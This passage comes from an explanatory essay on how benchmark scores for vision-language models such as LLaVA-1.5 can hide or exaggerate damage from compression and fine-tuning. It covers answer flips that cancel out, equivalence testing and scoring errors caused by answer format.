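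A second sequence began with medical abstracts and ended with Welsh. After the anime step, POPE accuracy fell to 81.9 percent, the MME total fell from 1,123 to 968, and perplexity on general text reached 1,950. POPE therefore revealed the damage in this sequence but not in the first, perhaps because the damage was greater. In both sequences, the third step brought POPE and general-text perplexity back to about their original levels. A developer who tested only the final model would have missed the collapse, though much of the damage was gone by then.

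Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, can also affect scores on some tests more than others. In *Does Acceleration Cause Hidden Instability in Vision Language Models?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight ways of making models more efficient. After 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, LLaVA-1.5 lost 0.5 points on POPE, 0.9 on VQAv2, 1.1 on GQA and 1.6 on MMBench. It lost 4.8 points on OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge.

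Quantization may have damaged the model's knowledge more than its vision, but OK-VQA answers are free text, so part of the drop could come from different wording. OK-VQA scores seem to depend on more than knowledge, since the newer LLaVA-Next, before any compression, scored 44.2 against 53.4 for the older LLaVA-1.5, even though it did better on all nine of the other tests.

A third kind of change replaces the image encoder with one trained to withstand deliberately altered images. Such encoders can be worse on ordinary images. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) reports that two versions of LLaVA with these encoders lost about 50 and 30 percent of their accuracy on unaltered images from TextVQA, which tests reading. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) reports average POPE scores of 82.0 and 82.9 for LLaVA with two other robust encoders, only a few points below the usual 86 or so. The two papers tested different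 encoders, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the pattern seen with shrunken images, which impaired reading but not object recognition.

POPE can also be the most sensitive test in a set. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the token compression method FastV lowered LLaVA-1.5's POPE score by 3.4 points, the largest drop on any of their ten benchmarks. The MMBench score rose by 0.1, and the TextVQA score fell by 0.2. A developer who skipped POPE because it seemed too easy would have missed most of this loss.

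Accuracy doesn't capture some properties of a model. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) examined quantized versions of ten models like CLIP, which match images with text but don't generate answers. Depending on the model, quantization could improve calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It could also make the model worse on images unlike its training data and more reliant on misleading correlations. None of the five tests measures calibration, so it can change while the scores stay the same.

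These cases limit the first premise but don't fully refute it. General benchmarks do detect some forgetting. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) found that training more of a 7-billion-parameter model's weights on one narrow task generally caused a larger drop in its average score on other benchmarks. But an average doesn't show which ability declined, and a steady score on one test is poor evidence about abilities the test doesn't use.

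### Equal scores, different answers

The third premise is that gains don't offset losses, but Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that the two often nearly cancel out. The premise seems the safest because a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and on a question with four options, a wrong answer that changes at random becomes right only one time in three.

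The researchers compared language models without image input before and after compression, and counted the answers that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six kinds of quantization changed accuracy by at most 2 points across seven tests, but up to 13.6 percent of items flipped. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2021 study of compressed language models had already proposed a flip rate, which it called "label loyalty".

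Gains and losses can cancel because wrong answers change more easily than right ones. Dutta and colleagues measured the top margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For the language model Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the average margin on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. A small disturbance is more likely to reverse the order of two choices when the margin is narrow. After one form of 4-bit quantization, 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones changed.

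Suppose this model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. Thirty right answers become wrong. About 53 wrong answers change, and if 40 percent of those become right, the model gains 21 correct answers. Accuracy falls by 0.9 points, although 51 answers have flipped between right and wrong. The other 32 changed answers go from one wrong option to another, and Dutta and colleagues don't count them as flips.

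Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in vision-language models. They report the share of all items on which the answer changed and the share on which it went from right to wrong. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5 after one token compression method (SparseVLM) and two kinds of quantization. A negative drop means the score rose, and the drop on POPE is in F1.

| Test | SparseVLM: drop | Right to wrong | AWQ, 4-bit: drop | Right to wrong | LLM.int8(), 8-bit: drop | Right to wrong |
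|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 | 1.4 | 3.3% | 0.4 | 3.9% | 0.1 | 0.6% |
| GQA | 2.5 | 5.8% | 1.0 | 5.2% | −0.1 | 0.9% |
| MMBench | 0.1 | 2.7% | 1.4 | 4.0% | −0.3 | 1.0% |
| POPE | 0.3 | 2.3% | 1.9 | 4.5% | 0.5 | 0.5% |

With SparseVLM, the MMBench score fell by only 0.1 points, but the model got 2.7 percent of the items wrong that it had previously gotten right. It must have also gotten almost as many right that it had previously gotten wrong. The 8-bit method changed far fewer answers, but the overall scores barely show this difference.

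The share of changed answers can be misleading on tests with free-form answers. After quantization with AWQ, 45 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers on TextVQA were different, yet its score rose by 2.3 points. Many of the answers probably changed only in wording. On POPE, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", every changed answer goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

One objection is that these flips are mostly noise. If a model scored two options almost equally, its right answer was close to a guess, and losing that point isn't a loss of ability. The top margins support this view. Some flips also occur without any change to the model, so *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) reruns the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to count these. But this background rate can't explain all the flips, because for LLaVA-1.5, AWQ turned about six times as many right VQAv2 answers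 wrong as the 8-bit method did.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough when the intended use closely resembles the benchmark. For other uses, they argue that a compressed model should behave like the original. They tested compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of conversations graded by GPT-4, and those with many flips did significantly worse, even when their accuracy on the other tests had hardly changed. This is good evidence that flips can be a warning sign in language models, but nobody seems to have done the same experiment with LLaVA-Bench.

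A real improvement also produces flips, so it helps to report losses and gains separately and to see where they occur. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) does this by subject for language models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, instruction tuning led to forgetting of 8.2 percent overall, 16.5 percent on questions about culture and 4.2 percent in mathematics.

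Flips matter most when people rely on a model's answers to particular cases. Sun and colleagues applied three acceleration methods to LLaVA-Med, a medical model, and tested it on questions about radiology images. The average score fell by at most 0.3 points, but between 4.5 and 5.1 percent of the answers went from right to wrong. A hospital that had checked the original model on certain cases couldn't assume that the faster version would still get them right.

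A model can also come closer to giving a wrong answer without giving it. On POPE, a model answers "yes" if it gives "yes" a higher score than "no", so the gap between the two scores can shrink a lot before the answer changes. Saha and colleagues measured this in LLaVA-1.5. With 4-bit weights, the model changed only 265 of its 9,000 answers, and its accuracy was 85.9 percent, compared with 86.1 percent with 8-bit weights.

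To see whether the scores had moved, they compared two shifts on each question. Let $q$ be the shift in the yes-or-no scores that compression causes, and $d$ the shift that results from replacing the visual tokens with an average one. Their measure is

$$\text{PRS} = \frac{\langle q, d \rangle}{\lVert d \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. A value of 0 means that compression didn't move the scores toward those of a model without image information, and 1 means that it moved them all the way. The average was 0.009 with 8-bit weights and 0.076 with 4-bit weights.

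Saha and colleagues advise against concluding from this shift that the compressed model relies less on the image. When they used a plain gray image in place of average tokens, the shift disappeared or changed direction. The changed answers also matched those of the model without image information no more often than chance would predict. The experiment does show that answers can stay the same while the scores behind them change, which may matter for harder images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, AWQ changed 16.3 percent of answers on the original VQAv2 images and 19.1 percent on versions with added noise, blur and similar disturbances.

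A score may have dropped even if a test finds no significant drop. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* therefore uses equivalence testing. The researcher first chooses the largest acceptable loss, say 1 point, and calls the two models equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. An interval from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.1 fails this test, even though it contains zero and the drop is therefore not significant. Passing shows only that the model kept its score within the chosen limit, so the other premises still need checking.

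### False alarms and false gains

The fourth premise can be wrong in two ways. A score can fall even though the model has lost none of the ability the test is meant to measure, and a change in the form of the answers can hide a real loss.

Training a model to explain its answers or to decline questions about people can lower its scores on VQAv2, GQA or MMBench without making its vision worse.

Palacios and colleagues found that Cambrian-8B scored 8.5 percent on CV-Bench, while the other seven models scored between 54 and 79 percent. The researchers attribute its low score to the format of its answers. Cambrian-8B scored 33.7 percent without the images, so a lack of visual information can't explain its lower score with them. A model that does worse with the images than without them probably has a formatting problem.

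Llama-3.2-Vision-90B has a stranger result in the same table, with 81.4 on MMBench and an F1 of 0.0 on POPE. Palacios and colleagues don't explain the zero, but their other results narrow down the possibilities. An F1 of zero means the scoring program counted no correct "yes" answers. Either the model never answered "yes" when an object was present, or the program didn't recognize its answers.

Poor vision isn't a plausible cause, because the same model had the highest score of the eight on NaturalBench, 32.5 percent, where models without images score almost zero. A habit of always answering "no" is also unlikely. On MME, which consists of yes-or-no questions, Llama's normalized score was 65.7, while models without images scored between 30 and 41, so Llama could evidently answer "yes" when it should.

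The most likely cause is therefore the form of its answers or the way the program read them. For example, a program that accepts only the word "yes" would reject "Yes, there is a chair in the image." Someone would have to read the saved answers to be sure. The zero also lowers the model's average over twenty benchmarks to 61.5. With a POPE score of 86, similar to the other models' results, the average would be about 66.

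Answer format can also produce false gains. When Sun and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-VL to 4 bits with GPTQ, its score on the image questions of ScienceQA rose from 76.2 to 85.6. Quantization doesn't add scientific knowledge, so the compressed model may have given its answers in a form that the scoring program recognized more often. Scores on the other nine benchmarks fell by an average of 1.1 points, including a 3.7-point drop on OK-VQA. The ScienceQA gain canceled nearly all of these losses, so the average drop over all ten benchmarks was only 0.08 points.

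A drop caused by format isn't always harmless. A model that no longer answers with a letter when asked has lost an ability that users would notice, though it may interpret images as well as before. Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat on recent news and newly notable people and products. They tested seven groups of abilities and found that the models had become much worse at following instructions, which also lowered their scores on other abilities. Mixing some earlier training data into the fine-tuning reduced the damage.

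A developer can distinguish a loss of ability from a failure to follow the answer format by regrading the same saved answers with a more tolerant method, such as LAVE for VQAv2 or a language model that matches answers to options for MMBench. If the score recovers, the model still gives correct answers but no longer in the required form. If the score stays low, the model has probably lost some ability.
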